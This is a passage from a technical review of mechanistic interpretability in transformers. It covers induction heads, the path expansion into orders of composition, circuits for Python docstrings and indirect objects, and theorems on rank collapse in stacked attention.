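A virtual head also couldn't do the job by having one head copy B to the earlier A and another copy it from there. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, point out that heads never attend forwards, so B can only travel through positions at or after its own. The earlier A comes before B, so it can't receive B and pass it on.

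A different mechanism exists in GPT-2, which adds position vectors to the residual stream. According to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), an earlier head attends from the current A to the previous A and copies its position vector. The induction head uses this vector in its query, shifted forward by one, to attend to B, the token after the previous A. This is Q-composition instead of K-composition, but B still moves only once, so the term is again of order one.

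### Why one layer is not enough

A head computes the score for a source position from the residual stream at that position and at the current one. In a one-layer model, the residual stream at position 6 holds only B, so the score can't depend on the token before B. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation with *smeared-key* models, in which each head's key at a position is a learned mixture of the usual key there and the key one position back. Ordinary one-layer models form no induction heads and get little better at prediction as the context grows, but one-layer models with smeared keys do get better.

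Xu and colleagues made a similar change to both keys and values and trained models on random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, in which a repeated token always had the same successor. A standard one-layer model struggled to learn this rule. A standard two-layer model and a one-layer model with the change both learned it perfectly, but the modified one-layer model converged much faster. Their models had MLPs as well as attention. The change produces induction when the key comes entirely from the preceding token and the value entirely from the current one, as the previous-token head arranges in a two-layer model.

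These experiments make classifying induction heads as order one seem less arbitrary. An attention-only model with one smeared-key layer has no terms above order one, and it can copy B with the same kind of term as the two-layer model, whose extra layer supplies a shifted key.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer can solve the task on inputs of length $n$ only if the product of its number of heads, embedding dimension and bits of precision grows at least in proportion to $n$. A two-layer transformer with one head per layer can solve it with a fixed embedding dimension and precision that grows like $\log n$.

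The proof uses the transformer to send messages. Alice has $k$ bits, and Bob wants to know the one at a position only he knows. They combine their information into one input, in which Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others. The input ends with another question mark, so a model that solves induction must output the bit that followed the first question mark, which is the bit Bob wants.

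In a one-layer model, the score of each of Alice's bits depends on that bit and the final question mark, but not on the token Bob put before the bit. Alice can therefore compute her tokens' total attention weight and average value for every head without knowing Bob's choice. She sends him these numbers, and he adds his own tokens and finishes the computation. The message must contain at least $k$ bits, because Bob could have wanted any of Alice's bits, and its length is proportional to heads times dimension times precision. A previous-token head would break this argument, since it would mix Bob's choice into Alice's positions before she could summarise them.

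The bound allows any function to turn the final vector into an answer, so adding an MLP after the attention layer doesn't avoid it. But it constrains a model only when the input is long relative to the model's size. A layer with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has a size of about 147,000 by this measure, and the models that Olsson and colleagues trained read at most 8,192 tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why their one-layer models never formed induction heads, and the smeared-key experiment is better evidence on that question.

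### The attention score as a sum

Freezing the patterns hides the computation that produced them, but that computation has an expansion too. Before the softmax, the score that a second-layer head at position $i$ gives to position $j$ is, up to a constant scale,

$$\big(x_i + (H_1x)_i\big)^\top W_{QK} \big(x_j + (H_1x)_j\big).$$

Multiplying out gives four groups of terms:

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j \;+\; x_i^\top W_{QK} (H_1x)_j \;+\; (H_1x)_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j \;+\; (H_1x)_i^\top W_{QK} (H_1x)_j .$$

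Here $x$ is the embedded text and $H_1x$ is the output of the first layer. The four groups involve, in order, no composition, K-composition alone, Q-composition alone, and both together. Splitting $H_1$ into its 12 heads gives the 1, 12, 12 and 144 terms counted earlier.

The induction head's match comes from one of the 12 K-composition terms. If the previous-token head attends only to the previous token, its output at position 6 is $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} x_5$, and the term is

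$$x_{20}^\top\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, x_5 .$$

Since both positions hold A, its size is the diagonal entry for A in the matrix $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} W_E$, which has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. An induction head that works for any token needs large positive entries all along this diagonal. Olsson and colleagues turned this into a measure by weighting each earlier head's matrix by how much that head attends to the previous token, adding the matrices, and taking the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries). In small models the result correlated well with a behavioural test of where heads attend on repeated random tokens.

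One such term does not account for a whole attention pattern. In a replication published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention scores in two-layer attention-only models with idealised ones. He measured each replacement by the share it recovered of the loss increase from removing the head. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% for the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact single-token matches recovered about 65%, and allowing matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. Matching two tokens requires more terms of the expansion. For example, a term with first-layer heads on both the query and key sides can compare the token before the current one with the token two before the source.

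Elhage and colleagues do not spell out the variants of their algorithm that would isolate Q- or K-composition. In a two-layer model, one could test K-composition by running the first layer normally, then computing each second-layer head's queries and values from the full stream, $x + H_1x$, and its keys from $x$ alone. The head would compute a new pattern from these queries and keys, and the rise in loss would measure how much the model relies on K-composition. To test Q-composition, one would instead compute the queries from $x$ alone and the keys from the full stream. One could also drop just the 144 terms with first-layer heads on both sides by adding up only the first three of the four groups. In a deeper model, new patterns in one layer would change the content that later layers receive, so the experimenter would have to decide which of those changes to allow.

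Truncating an attention score is less straightforward than truncating the logits, because the score goes immediately into a softmax. Suppose a head can attend to 1,000 positions, all with a score of 0 except the correct one, where two K-composition terms each add 3. The correct position gets 0.1% of the attention with neither term, 2% with one, and 29% with both. The term added first therefore raises attention by about 2 percentage points and the term added second by about 27, although they are the same size.

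Dropping both terms would cut the head's copying of B by a factor of almost 290. The head's OV matrix would not change, and its term would still have order one.

### Removing one head and keeping the patterns

Olsson and colleagues also used frozen patterns to test individual heads. They trained transformers with one to six layers and 12 heads per layer, some with MLPs and some without, and removed heads one at a time at many points during training. They ran more than 50,000 of these ablations, each on 10,000 pieces of text.

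Their main outcome was *in-context learning*, which they defined as how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed.

The experiment uses a *pattern-preserving ablation*, which replaces one head's output with zeros and forces every head to use its frozen attention pattern. In a *full ablation*, later heads compute new patterns from what remains in the residual stream. The two methods can give very different results for a previous-token head. A full ablation removes the previous-token information that induction heads use as keys, so they can no longer find their matches. A pattern-preserving ablation leaves the induction heads'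 patterns intact and removes only the content that the previous-token head contributes, so that head could look dispensable.

Olsson and colleagues note that a pattern-preserving ablation of a head in an attention-only model subtracts every term that contains that head. With two layers of 12 heads each, it subtracts 13 terms, which are the head's own term and 12 virtual heads. With six such layers, it subtracts $13^5$, or 371,293. Truncation groups the terms of the same sum by order instead of by head.

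In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads, from the time they formed until the end of training. Removing most other heads increased the measure of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some tokens are predictable both from context and in other ways, so when the other ways fail, context has more left to contribute. The measure is therefore awkward, since damaging a model can improve its score. They could not explain one exception in the six-layer model, where removing a head that was not an induction head had an effect much like undoing the change early in training. For models with MLPs, they treat the ablations as only suggestive about how much in-context learning comes from induction heads, because removing a head also changes what the MLPs compute.

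These ablations support truncation more strongly in two-layer models than in deeper ones. In a two-layer model, all the virtual heads together have a small effect, so the performance lost by removing an induction head probably comes from the order-one terms. The source is less clear in deeper models. The induction heads in these attention-only models formed in the last layer, so no later head could move their output again, but their values can still include content that earlier heads moved. Removing an induction head from a six-layer model therefore deletes terms of every order from one to six, and the loss could come from any of them.

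### Reading single-head terms from the weights

A one-layer model has no terms above order one, so truncating at order one is exact. Elhage and colleagues went further and described such models as ensembles of bigrams and skip-trigrams, whose tables one can read from the weights without running the model. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research objected that this description is false as a mathematical claim and gave a small counterexample.

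Suppose there are only four possible texts: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The task is to predict the last character from the first three. The last character is T if the text starts with AC or BD, and F otherwise, so neither of the first two characters helps alone.

Let $g$ be the logit of T minus the logit of F. In an ensemble of skip-trigrams, $g$ is a contribution from the first character plus a contribution from the second plus a constant, since the current token is always Q. It follows that

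$$g(\text{AC}) + g(\text{BD}) = g(\text{AD}) + g(\text{BC}),$$

because both sides add up the same contributions. A correct model needs the left side to be positive and the right side to be negative, which is impossible.

Shlegeris's solution uses one attention layer with two heads. For each token, the table gives its score when the head attends from Q and what the head writes if it attends to that token.

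| Token | Head 1 score | Head 1 writes | Head 2 score | Head 2 writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100,000 | nothing | 100,000 | nothing |
| B | 100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |

After BCQ, head 1 puts all its attention on B and writes nothing. Head 2 attends to C, not B, and correctly writes F. When the text starts with A, head 1 writes the answer and head 2 writes nothing.

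Two heads are the minimum here. A single head's contribution to $g$ is a weighted sum divided by the total weight. Dividing by the total, which is positive, can't change the sign, and the weighted sum obeys the same identity as the skip-trigrams, so one head fails for the same reason. In *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) proved more generally that one layer with $k$ heads can compute whether the number of ones among $k$ bits is odd, but not among $k+1$ bits, however wide or precise the model is. They also showed that $2^n$ heads are enough for any yes-or-no function of $n$ bits. Terms of order one can therefore add up to complicated behaviour even without a second layer.

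Reading Shlegeris's model from its weights, one entry at a time, is misleading. Head 1 has the skip-trigram "C … Q" to T, and head 2 has "C … Q" to F, with equal scores, so a reader would conclude that they cancel and that C doesn't help predict the answer. That is true of C on its own, but the model uses C in context and gets all four texts right. The recorded attention patterns show how. After ACQ, head 1 gives C a weight of one and head 2 gives it a weight of zero, and the two single-head terms add up to the correct answer.

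The counterexample thus undermines the practice of reading each term's contribution from the weights, but not the path expansion itself. Competition for attention matters even without such extreme scores. A token with a score of 2 gets 42% of the attention if it competes with 10 tokens that score 0, but only 0.7% if it competes with 1,000, so the same weight entries produce contributions that differ by a factor of 58. Shlegeris suggests that a head that relates nouns in news articles might have no effect in computer code, because it attends to Python keywords and writes nothing, which a reader could not tell from its noun entries.

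One of the framework's authors replied that he thinks of this as competition between skip-trigrams, much as proteins with a higher binding affinity can block others from binding. Both sides agree about the mathematics but differ on whether a table of affinities counts as understanding a model when the outcome depends on what else is present. Shlegeris also tried to check how well the approximation describes real one-layer language models, and says it works somewhat but not excellently. That is a reason to use patterns recorded on real text when judging single-head terms, and to treat entries from the weights as candidates to check.

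### Splitting scores by feature

In large models with MLPs, listing the earlier heads behind an attention score explains little, because much of what the head reads comes from MLPs. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) keep the bilinear expansion but expand over *features* instead of earlier heads. They get these features from *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite a residual-stream vector as a sum of a limited number of active features, many of which a person can label. The score becomes a sum of products, each pairing one query-side feature with one key-side feature, plus terms for biases and for what the autoencoder misses. They call these products *QK attributions* and list them by size.

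Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, a text mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later stops after another "Aunt", which the model follows with "Sally". Anthropic's earlier method froze the attention patterns and found a strong direct connection from the first "Sally" to the output. Kamath and colleagues say this isn't a useful explanation because it leaves out why the model attended to "Sally". An order-one term in a two-layer model leaves out the same information.

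The QK attributions supply much of what is missing. The heads that copy "Sally" respond to names in general and, separately, to names of aunts and uncles. Other heads had already moved the information "Aunt" onto the token "Sally", as a previous-token head would. They did so because a feature for first names on the query side interacted with a feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side.

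To test this account, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the features for names of aunts and uncles at "Sally", but only in the key computations of between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect, which suggests that later heads normally compensate by attending to "Sally" themselves.

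In a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", a single matching term does not fully account for this model's attention score. When the text breaks off after the second "Mary", one interaction links "Mary" to a feature for the token after "Mary", which is literal induction. Another links features for aunts' and uncles' names on both sides. The cross terms between the two are weak, so at least two separate matches raise the score for the same position.

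The method also handles chains of heads differently from truncation. The number of chains between distant layers grows exponentially with the distance, so Kamath and colleagues describe the stream in terms of features at every layer and trace connections only between adjacent layers. Each connection then passes through at most one head, and a longer chain becomes a series of single steps with features in between. This approach loses linearity through the MLPs, so an attribution may hold only for the particular text.

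QK attributions explain scores, but an attention pattern also depends on how the scores at different positions compete. Kamath and colleagues have to look for the competitors that matter by hand, because they have no automatic way to find them. In Shlegeris's example, a list of attributions for the score of C would show nothing unusual after BCQ. One would have to look at the score of B to see why head 1 is silent.

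## Attention-only models on docstrings and indirect objects

Average loss can hide effects on particular tokens, so it helps to look at models doing one narrow task. In a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, the answer passes through one head, or two counting a head that rewrites it in place. In a tiny two-layer model trained to pick out an indirect object, removing the only virtual head ruins the predictions.

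### Completing a docstring

A *docstring* is the description at the top of a Python function, often with one line for each argument. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) studies a model that can fill in the argument names. The model has eight heads per layer and was trained on natural language and Python code. Its path expansion has 6,561 terms: 33 of order zero or one, 384 of order two, 2,048 of order three and 4,096 of order four.

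In one example, a function takes the arguments "load", "size", "files" and "last". Its docstring has ":param" lines for "load" and "size", and the model has to continue after a third ":param". The right answer is "files". The model gets about 75% of such prompts right.

The model could do this by finding the previous line's argument in the function definition and taking the one after it, by counting lines and taking the third argument, or by suppressing names that have already occurred twice. Heimersheim and Janiak are fairly sure that it does at least the first two. To isolate the first, they added more arguments to the definition, so that the other methods give wrong answers. The model's accuracy on these prompts is 56%, compared with 17% for guessing, and the correct name's logit is on average only 0.5 above the highest logit of a wrong name. A later test in *Efficient Automated Circuit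 Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) put the model's accuracy between 60% and 65%.

### Following the names through the layers

Heimersheim and Janiak relied mainly on patching. They overwrote one part of the model's computation at a time with values from a prompt in which some argument names were different. If the logit gap shrinks, that part carried information about those names. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the information is at each layer.

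They first changed "files" in the definition. Information about this argument stays at the argument's position until the last layer, where heads 3.0 and 3.6 copy it to the final position. (Head 3.6 is head 6 in layer 3, with both counted from zero.) Both heads attend to all the arguments in the definition, but about twice as much to "files", which fits the small logit gap.

To favour "files", heads 3.0 and 3.6 need the information that "size" comes just before it in the definition and was also the last argument in the docstring. In the definition, head 1.4 copies "size" to the comma after it, and head 2.0 copies it from the comma to "files". In the docstring, head 1.4 copies "size" from the line above to the final position. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 then match the two copies.

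Head 1.4 therefore does two jobs. At a comma it attends to the last few tokens, and at ":param" it acts as an induction head, attending to the token that followed an earlier ":param". It seems to depend on head 0.2 for a record of the preceding token, though Heimersheim and Janiak are less confident about this link. Their main experiments changed only argument names, so they could not detect a head that passes on information about ":param".

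Both "load" and "size" follow a ":param", so something must also make head 1.4 attend more to the more recent one. Swapping the position vectors between the two names hardly changed where head 1.4 attended, but swapping head 0.4's attention patterns at the two names reversed which one head 1.4 favored. Head 0.4 gives roughly constant scores, so the share of its attention that goes to the start of the text falls as the text gets longer, and this share works as a rough measure of position.

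### The highest order the circuit needs

The type of each link follows from where the information is located and whether the later head copies it or only uses it to choose where to attend.

| Earlier head | Later head | What the earlier head supplies | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 | A record at "size" in the docstring that ":param" came before it | K |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | A rough measure of position at each docstring name | K |
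| 1.4 | 2.0 | A copy of "size" at the comma in the definition | V |
| 2.0 | 3.0 and 3.6 | A copy of "size" at "files" | K |
| 1.4 | 3.0 and 3.6 | A copy of "size" at the final position | Q |
| 1.2 | 3.0 and 3.6 | A signal at docstring names that reduces attention to them | K |
| 0.5 | 3.0 and 3.6 | A transformed copy of "files" at its own position | V (probable) |

So heads 1.4 and 2.0 do form a useful virtual head, which carries "size" two tokens forward, much as Elhage and colleagues suggested two previous-token heads might. But the last layer uses the result in its keys. The frozen attention patterns already include that effect, so truncating at order one leaves the attention to "files" intact. If head 3.0 also copied "size" from that position to the final one, the resulting term would have order three and promote the wrong name.

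Head 3.0 or 3.6 moves "files" from the definition to the final position in one step. Heimersheim and Janiak count three levels of composition in the circuit, but the term that carries the answer has order one. The same is true of induction heads, though here a longer chain of heads determines the attention pattern.

Head 0.5 complicates the count because it acts almost entirely on the current token, adding a transformed copy of that token's embedding to the stream. Patching its output changes the logit gap by up to 1.1 at some positions, more than twice the average gap. At "files", heads 3.0 and 3.6 most likely include the transformed copy in what they pass on, which would take it through two heads. The circuit therefore probably uses terms of order two, even though the answer changes position only once. Patching by position can't separate the original embedding from the transformed copy,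 because they share a position.

It would be a mistake to read much into this extra order. When Heimersheim and Janiak forced head 0.5 to attend only to the current token, the logit gap fell by less than 0.1. Its pattern is then the identity, so the virtual head it forms with head 3.0 has the same pattern as head 3.0 alone. The two terms that carry "files" through head 3.0 add up to

$$A^{3.0} \otimes W_U W_{OV}^{3.0}\big(1 + W_{OV}^{0.5}\big) W_E .$$

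If we treat $(1 + W_{OV}^{0.5})W_E$ as a corrected embedding, the whole expression has order one again. Heimersheim and Janiak warn that methods that look for direct connections between heads and token embeddings may have to account for heads like this one. Truncation at order one is such a method, and without the correction it could make this model look more dependent on virtual heads than it is in any interesting sense.

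The published tests of the circuit remove heads or connections rather than whole orders, so they do not repeat the loss measurement that Elhage and colleagues made on a two-layer model. That measurement would take six runs on this model. On docstring prompts, the change in loss from order one to order two would show the combined effect of the transformed copies and any other virtual heads that the circuit leaves out.

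### How complete the circuit is

The table seems to leave out a good deal. When Heimersheim and Janiak kept its eight heads and replaced the outputs of all the others with outputs from altered prompts, accuracy fell from 56% to 42%. Restoring head 1.0 brought it to 48%, and restoring heads 0.1 and 2.3 as well brought it to 58%. Some heads seem to reduce accuracy, since removing only heads 0.0 and 2.2 from the full model raised it to 72%.

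That test allows any interaction among the eight heads, so it provides little evidence about which connections matter. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) tested the connections in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They rebuilt the circuit from the description as a graph of 37 connections, treating each head's queries, keys and values separately, and fed every other connection values from altered prompts.

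| Connections kept | Number | Average logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,377 | 0.48 |
| All those among the eight heads | 464 | −0.62 |
| Only those in the described circuit | 37 | −1.6 |
| A set found by automatic search | 258 | 0.58 |

With only the 37 connections, the model on average scores a wrong name higher than the correct one. The patching results are still good evidence that the links in the circuit exist, but those links aren't enough to produce the behaviour. The circuit shows that a chain of three heads need not produce a term of order three, but it doesn't show that terms of order one would be enough for this model, because some of the missing connections may well be V-composition.

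### Why the three-layer model failed

Heimersheim and Janiak chose this task because the four-layer model did much better on it than a similar three-layer model. This gap is odd because the main chains in their account pass through only three heads. When a reader asked about it, they called it a coincidence and said they would expect a three-layer model with more heads or a wider residual stream to learn the task.

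Neel Nanda, who trained the models, thought that the smaller one might have lacked data or capacity. The models were trained on 22 billion tokens, only about 4 billion of them Python, and their residual stream has 512 dimensions. Heimersheim and Janiak later found that three-layer models with MLPs but otherwise the same properties could do the task.

MLPs add many parameters, which fits the capacity explanation. Alternatively, an MLP might transform a token in place, as head 0.5 does, freeing an attention layer to move information. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the three-layer model's failure is not evidence that the task needs high-order terms.

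### Indirect objects with a single layer

In *indirect object identification*, a model reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Adhikari reduced the task to symbols. Each input has a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker that asks for the answer. Six names give 60 possible inputs, and every training batch contained all 60. The models have an eight-dimensional residual stream and no MLPs or layer normalisation. The path expansion therefore holds without any scale factors when the attention patterns are frozen.

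A model with no attention gives each of the six names a probability of about one in six. A one-layer model with one head splits the probability evenly between the two names in the input. A one-layer model with two heads gets every input right without any terms above order one.

A hand-built version shows why two heads are enough. The first head attends equally to the first two names and raises the logit of each by 3. The second attends to the third name, which repeats one of the first two, and lowers its logit by 3. The repeated name ends at 0, the same as the four absent names, and the correct one ends at 3.

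One head can't do both jobs, at least if it attends by position and treats all names alike. Let $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ be its attention to the three names. If the head raises the logits of the names it attends to, it must have $w_1 > w_2 + w_3$ when the second name is the repeated one, and $w_2 > w_1 + w_3$ when the first is. These inequalities can't both hold. If the head lowers those logits instead, it can put the correct name above the repeated one, but names absent from the prompt will have higher logits than either.

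The trained heads resemble this solution. The first head attends to the first two names and mostly promotes both, and the second mostly writes the difference between the correct and incorrect names. When Adhikari added the two outputs, the incorrect name roughly cancelled. The two roles aren't fully separate, since the second head's output also promotes the correct name directly and, to some extent, both names together.

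Adhikari also reports that the second head attends to the third name and to whichever of the first two is not repeated. This can hold only on average. In a single layer, a name's attention score depends on that name, its position and the final marker, so for a given pair of names, the ratio of attention on the first to attention on the second is the same whichever one is repeated. The third name can change only the total attention those two receive.

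### The same task with a virtual head

Adhikari also trained a two-layer model with one head per layer. Its expansion has four terms: the direct path, two single-head terms and one virtual head. At the third name, the first-layer head attends more to the name that is not repeated. From the final position, the second-layer head attends to what the first head has gathered at the third name. Information about the answer therefore moves twice, which is V-composition.

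To see how much each type of composition mattered, Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from the input to the second head's query, key and value matrices, one at a time.

| Composition removed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Q | About 100 percentage points |
| V | About 93.33 points |
| K | About 26.67 points |

Removing V-composition this way is the same as truncating at order one. The second head's queries and keys are still computed from the full stream, so its attention pattern doesn't change, but its values come from the embeddings alone. The final stream is $x + H_1x + H_2x$, as in the third run of the algorithm that Elhage and colleagues used.

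This result is very different from theirs. If the accuracy covers all 60 inputs and started at 100%, the truncated model gets only 4 right, while guessing among the six names would get about 10. The lower-order terms are therefore misleading without the virtual head. Adhikari subtracted all of the first layer's output, including the part that stays constant across inputs, and losing that part may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

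In the ablations, removing V-composition from this model does far more harm than removing K-composition, and the body of Adhikari's paper concludes that the model relies heavily on Q and V. These findings fit poorly with the abstract, which describes the composition as mainly query-key.

This model is an extreme case because each head can write to and read from all eight dimensions of the stream, so the second head can hardly avoid reading what the first wrote. The heads that Elhage and colleagues studied each use only a small part of the stream. Adhikari points out that the two-layer model could have confined its heads to separate four-dimensional subspaces, which would have made it equivalent to the one-layer solution. Training found a solution with composition instead, which Adhikari takes as a hint that such solutions are easier to find. The task doesn't determine the order a model needs,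 since one trained network solves it at order one and another fails without order two.

### The longer circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) explains how GPT-2 small does the natural-language version of the task with a circuit of 26 of its 144 heads, grouped into seven classes. *Name-mover heads* copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) stop the name movers from attending to the repeated name by writing into their queries, which is Q-composition. The circuit is long, but individual name movers still carry the correct name from its own position to the end in one step, as happens with "files" in the docstring model.

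GPT-2 small has MLPs, however, so "order" applies to it only loosely. The circuit is also incomplete. Conmy and colleagues built a version with 1,041 connections from the published description, with the MLPs included. The correct name led by 3.24 logits in that version, compared with 4.11 in the full model. The full model itself answered only 79.7% of prompts correctly in a test reported in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

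Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be complicated because training on general text requires them to do many things at once. That may be right, but the tasks also differ. In the symbolic version the repeated name always comes third, so a head can find it by position. When Adhikari retrained the one-layer model without position vectors, accuracy was only about 70%. In English sentences the names can be anywhere, and Adhikari did not test how well the two-head solution works when length or syntax varies.

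### Nested brackets in a two-layer language model

A third case is a two-layer attention-only model trained on ordinary text, with eight heads per layer and a 256-dimensional residual stream. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) followed its heads through training and found what they call a *multigram circuit*. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, here typically three or four long, that may have gaps. The simplest multigrams with gaps are skip-trigrams, which a single head can predict. Longer multigrams may need heads in both layers.

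Their clearest example is a second-layer head, 1.5, that specialises in closing brackets and quotation marks. They replaced the first-layer multigram heads' outputs with their averages, but only in the input to head 1.5. By the end of training, this increased the loss on closing a quotation inside parentheses and had little effect on closing parentheses with nothing nested in them. So head 1.5 seems to use the first layer for the nested case but not the simple one.

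The functions of the first-layer heads had changed by then. Early in training, head 0.7 helped complete words such as "transformation", and later it supported bracket matching. Prediction of "ago" after a period of time moved from a first-layer head to a second-layer one. This fits Elhage and colleagues' advice to concentrate on second-layer heads.

It is unknown whether any of this is V-composition. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues ran the model with the first-layer heads averaged out, saved the output of head 1.5, and inserted it into a normal run. This changes the head's queries, keys and values together, so it can't isolate V-composition. They define composition scores for all three but present only the K-composition scores as evidence. Those scores rise together late in training, which suggests coordination. Their size is weaker evidence, because the plotted scores for the first-layer multigram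 heads stay below about 0.1, and two randomly oriented heads in a 256-dimensional stream would score about 0.06.

The circuit could work without V-composition. A first-layer head could record at an opening quotation mark that a parenthesis came earlier, and head 1.5 could use that record in its key. Head 1.5 could also copy the record to the current position, which would be a term of order two. Repeating the experiment with head 1.5's attention pattern frozen, so that only its values change, would distinguish between these two uses of the record.

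## Six-layer attention networks on three small tasks

The docstring and indirect-object circuits follow individual chains of heads, whereas Dong and colleagues compared short paths with long ones as groups. They trained networks of six attention layers to memorise labels, sort letters and find the outline of a set of points. Paths through one head did fairly well on their own, while longer paths did little better than guessing. They concluded that such networks behave like ensembles of shallow ones, as earlier researchers had suggested for image-recognition networks.

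They had expected this result because of their theorem about attention without skip connections. The theorem supports the conclusion less well than it seems to, and the experiment does not measure what truncation would lose.

### Why stacked attention makes positions alike

Attention averages vectors, and averages tend to differ less than the vectors that went into them. Suppose a head attends over two positions, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 from the first position and 0.4 and 0.6 from the second. The difference between the two averages is 0.3 times the original difference. Six such layers would leave about 0.07% of it. If all positions end up with the same vector, the matrix with one row per position has rank one, so researchers call this process *rank collapse*.

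Classical results on products of averaging matrices already predict a collapse by some constant factor per layer. Dong and colleagues proved that it can go much faster, because attention patterns depend on the vectors they average. Write the vectors as $X = \mathbf{1}x^\top + R$, where $x$ is a vector common to all positions and the *residual* $R$ is whatever distinguishes them. A softmax ignores any amount added equally to all the scores in its row, and once such amounts are gone the pattern is

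$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{R\, W_{QK} R^\top}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}} + \mathbf{1} r^\top\right),$$

where $d_{qk}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The second term gives every position the same scores. Only the first term lets positions attend differently, and it is quadratic in $R$. The new residual comes from these small differences in attention acting on $R$ itself, so it scales with the cube of the old one.

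For $L$ layers of $H$ heads with no skip connections, the theorem is

$$\lVert \mathrm{res}(X^L)\rVert \;\le\; \left(\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}} \lVert \mathrm{res}(X)\rVert^{3^L},$$

where $\mathrm{res}$ denotes the residual and $\beta$ is an upper limit, for every head, on the size of its QK matrix times the size of its OV matrix. Without skip connections there are $H^L$ paths, all of length $L$. Adding layers multiplies the number of paths, but under this bound each of them shrinks so much faster that the extra paths don't help.

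Dong and colleagues say the bound guarantees collapse when $c = 4\beta H/\sqrt{d_{qk}}$ is below 1 and, in the single-head version, when the residual is small. If $r$ is the size of the initial residual, the bound shrinks with depth only if $cr^2 < 1$. With $c = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, it is 0.5 after one layer, 0.06 after two and 0.0001 after three. With $r = 2$, it is 4, then 32, then 16,384, which is too large to constrain the residual. One step of the proof also replaces $e^x$ with $1 + 2x$, which is an upper bound only for $x$ between 0 and about 1.26. The theorem is therefore about positions that are already fairly similar.

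Collapse seems to be more common in practice than the theorem requires. When Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the positions quickly became alike in all three language models. They also trained a single layer to move two points along opposite arcs of a circle, then applied it repeatedly to its own output. Without MLPs or skip connections, the points drifted together, though more slowly as the hidden dimension increased from 32 to 128.

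### What changes with skip connections

With skip connections, the expansion includes short paths, and the direct path carries the differences between positions through to the end. Dong and colleagues show that these networks can avoid collapse at any depth and for any $\beta$, however small. Their example sets every value matrix to zero, so the output equals the input. Because such a network computes nothing, the example shows only that collapse isn't inevitable. Their upper bound for networks with skip connections is too large to be informative, and they left a tight lower bound as an open problem.

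Their inference that such networks rely heavily on short paths doesn't follow from the theorem. The cubic rate requires every layer to compute its attention pattern from vectors that earlier layers have already made alike. With skip connections, each layer computes its pattern from the full residual stream, where positions still differ, and a long path multiplies those patterns together. The differences between positions then shrink only at the ordinary rate, which depends on how sharply the heads attend. If each of two positions gives itself an attention weight of 0.95 and the other 0.05, six layers leave 53% of the difference. A chain of six previous-token heads hardly averages the vectors, since it mostly moves each one six positions along.

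Transformers without skip connections also give some evidence that long paths can carry useful information when the architecture and weights suit them, since every path in such a network has full length. *Cutting the Skip* (2025) describes a 2023 success in training one, which used modified attention to keep the representations from collapsing towards rank one.

### Layer normalisation and causal masks

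Dong and colleagues argued that layer normalisation does not help prevent collapse, because it only shifts and rescales vectors. Their proof also assumes that every position can attend to every other, whereas most language models use a *causal mask*, which restricts attention to the current and earlier positions. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues examined both points in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (2024).

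They found that a causal mask doesn't prevent collapse in pure attention. Collapse still occurs if the weights stay bounded and one token can reach all the others, directly or through intermediate positions, as the first token can under a causal mask. Their bound shrinks by a constant factor per layer, and it shrinks more slowly when heads attend only to nearby positions.

With layer normalisation, positions still collapse under the conditions Wu and colleagues set out for orthogonal value matrices, which only rotate or reflect vectors, but other value matrices can keep them apart indefinitely. Their simplest example has two positions with two-dimensional vectors, $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.5, -0.866)$. The second position divides its attention equally between them, and the value matrix turns $(a, b)$ into $(a, b + 2a)$. The first vector stays the same. For the second, averaging gives $(-0.25, 0.067)$,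 which the value matrix turns into $(-0.25, -0.433)$. This is half the original vector, and normalisation doubles it, so the next layer starts with the same two vectors. Without the doubling, the second vector would move towards the first.

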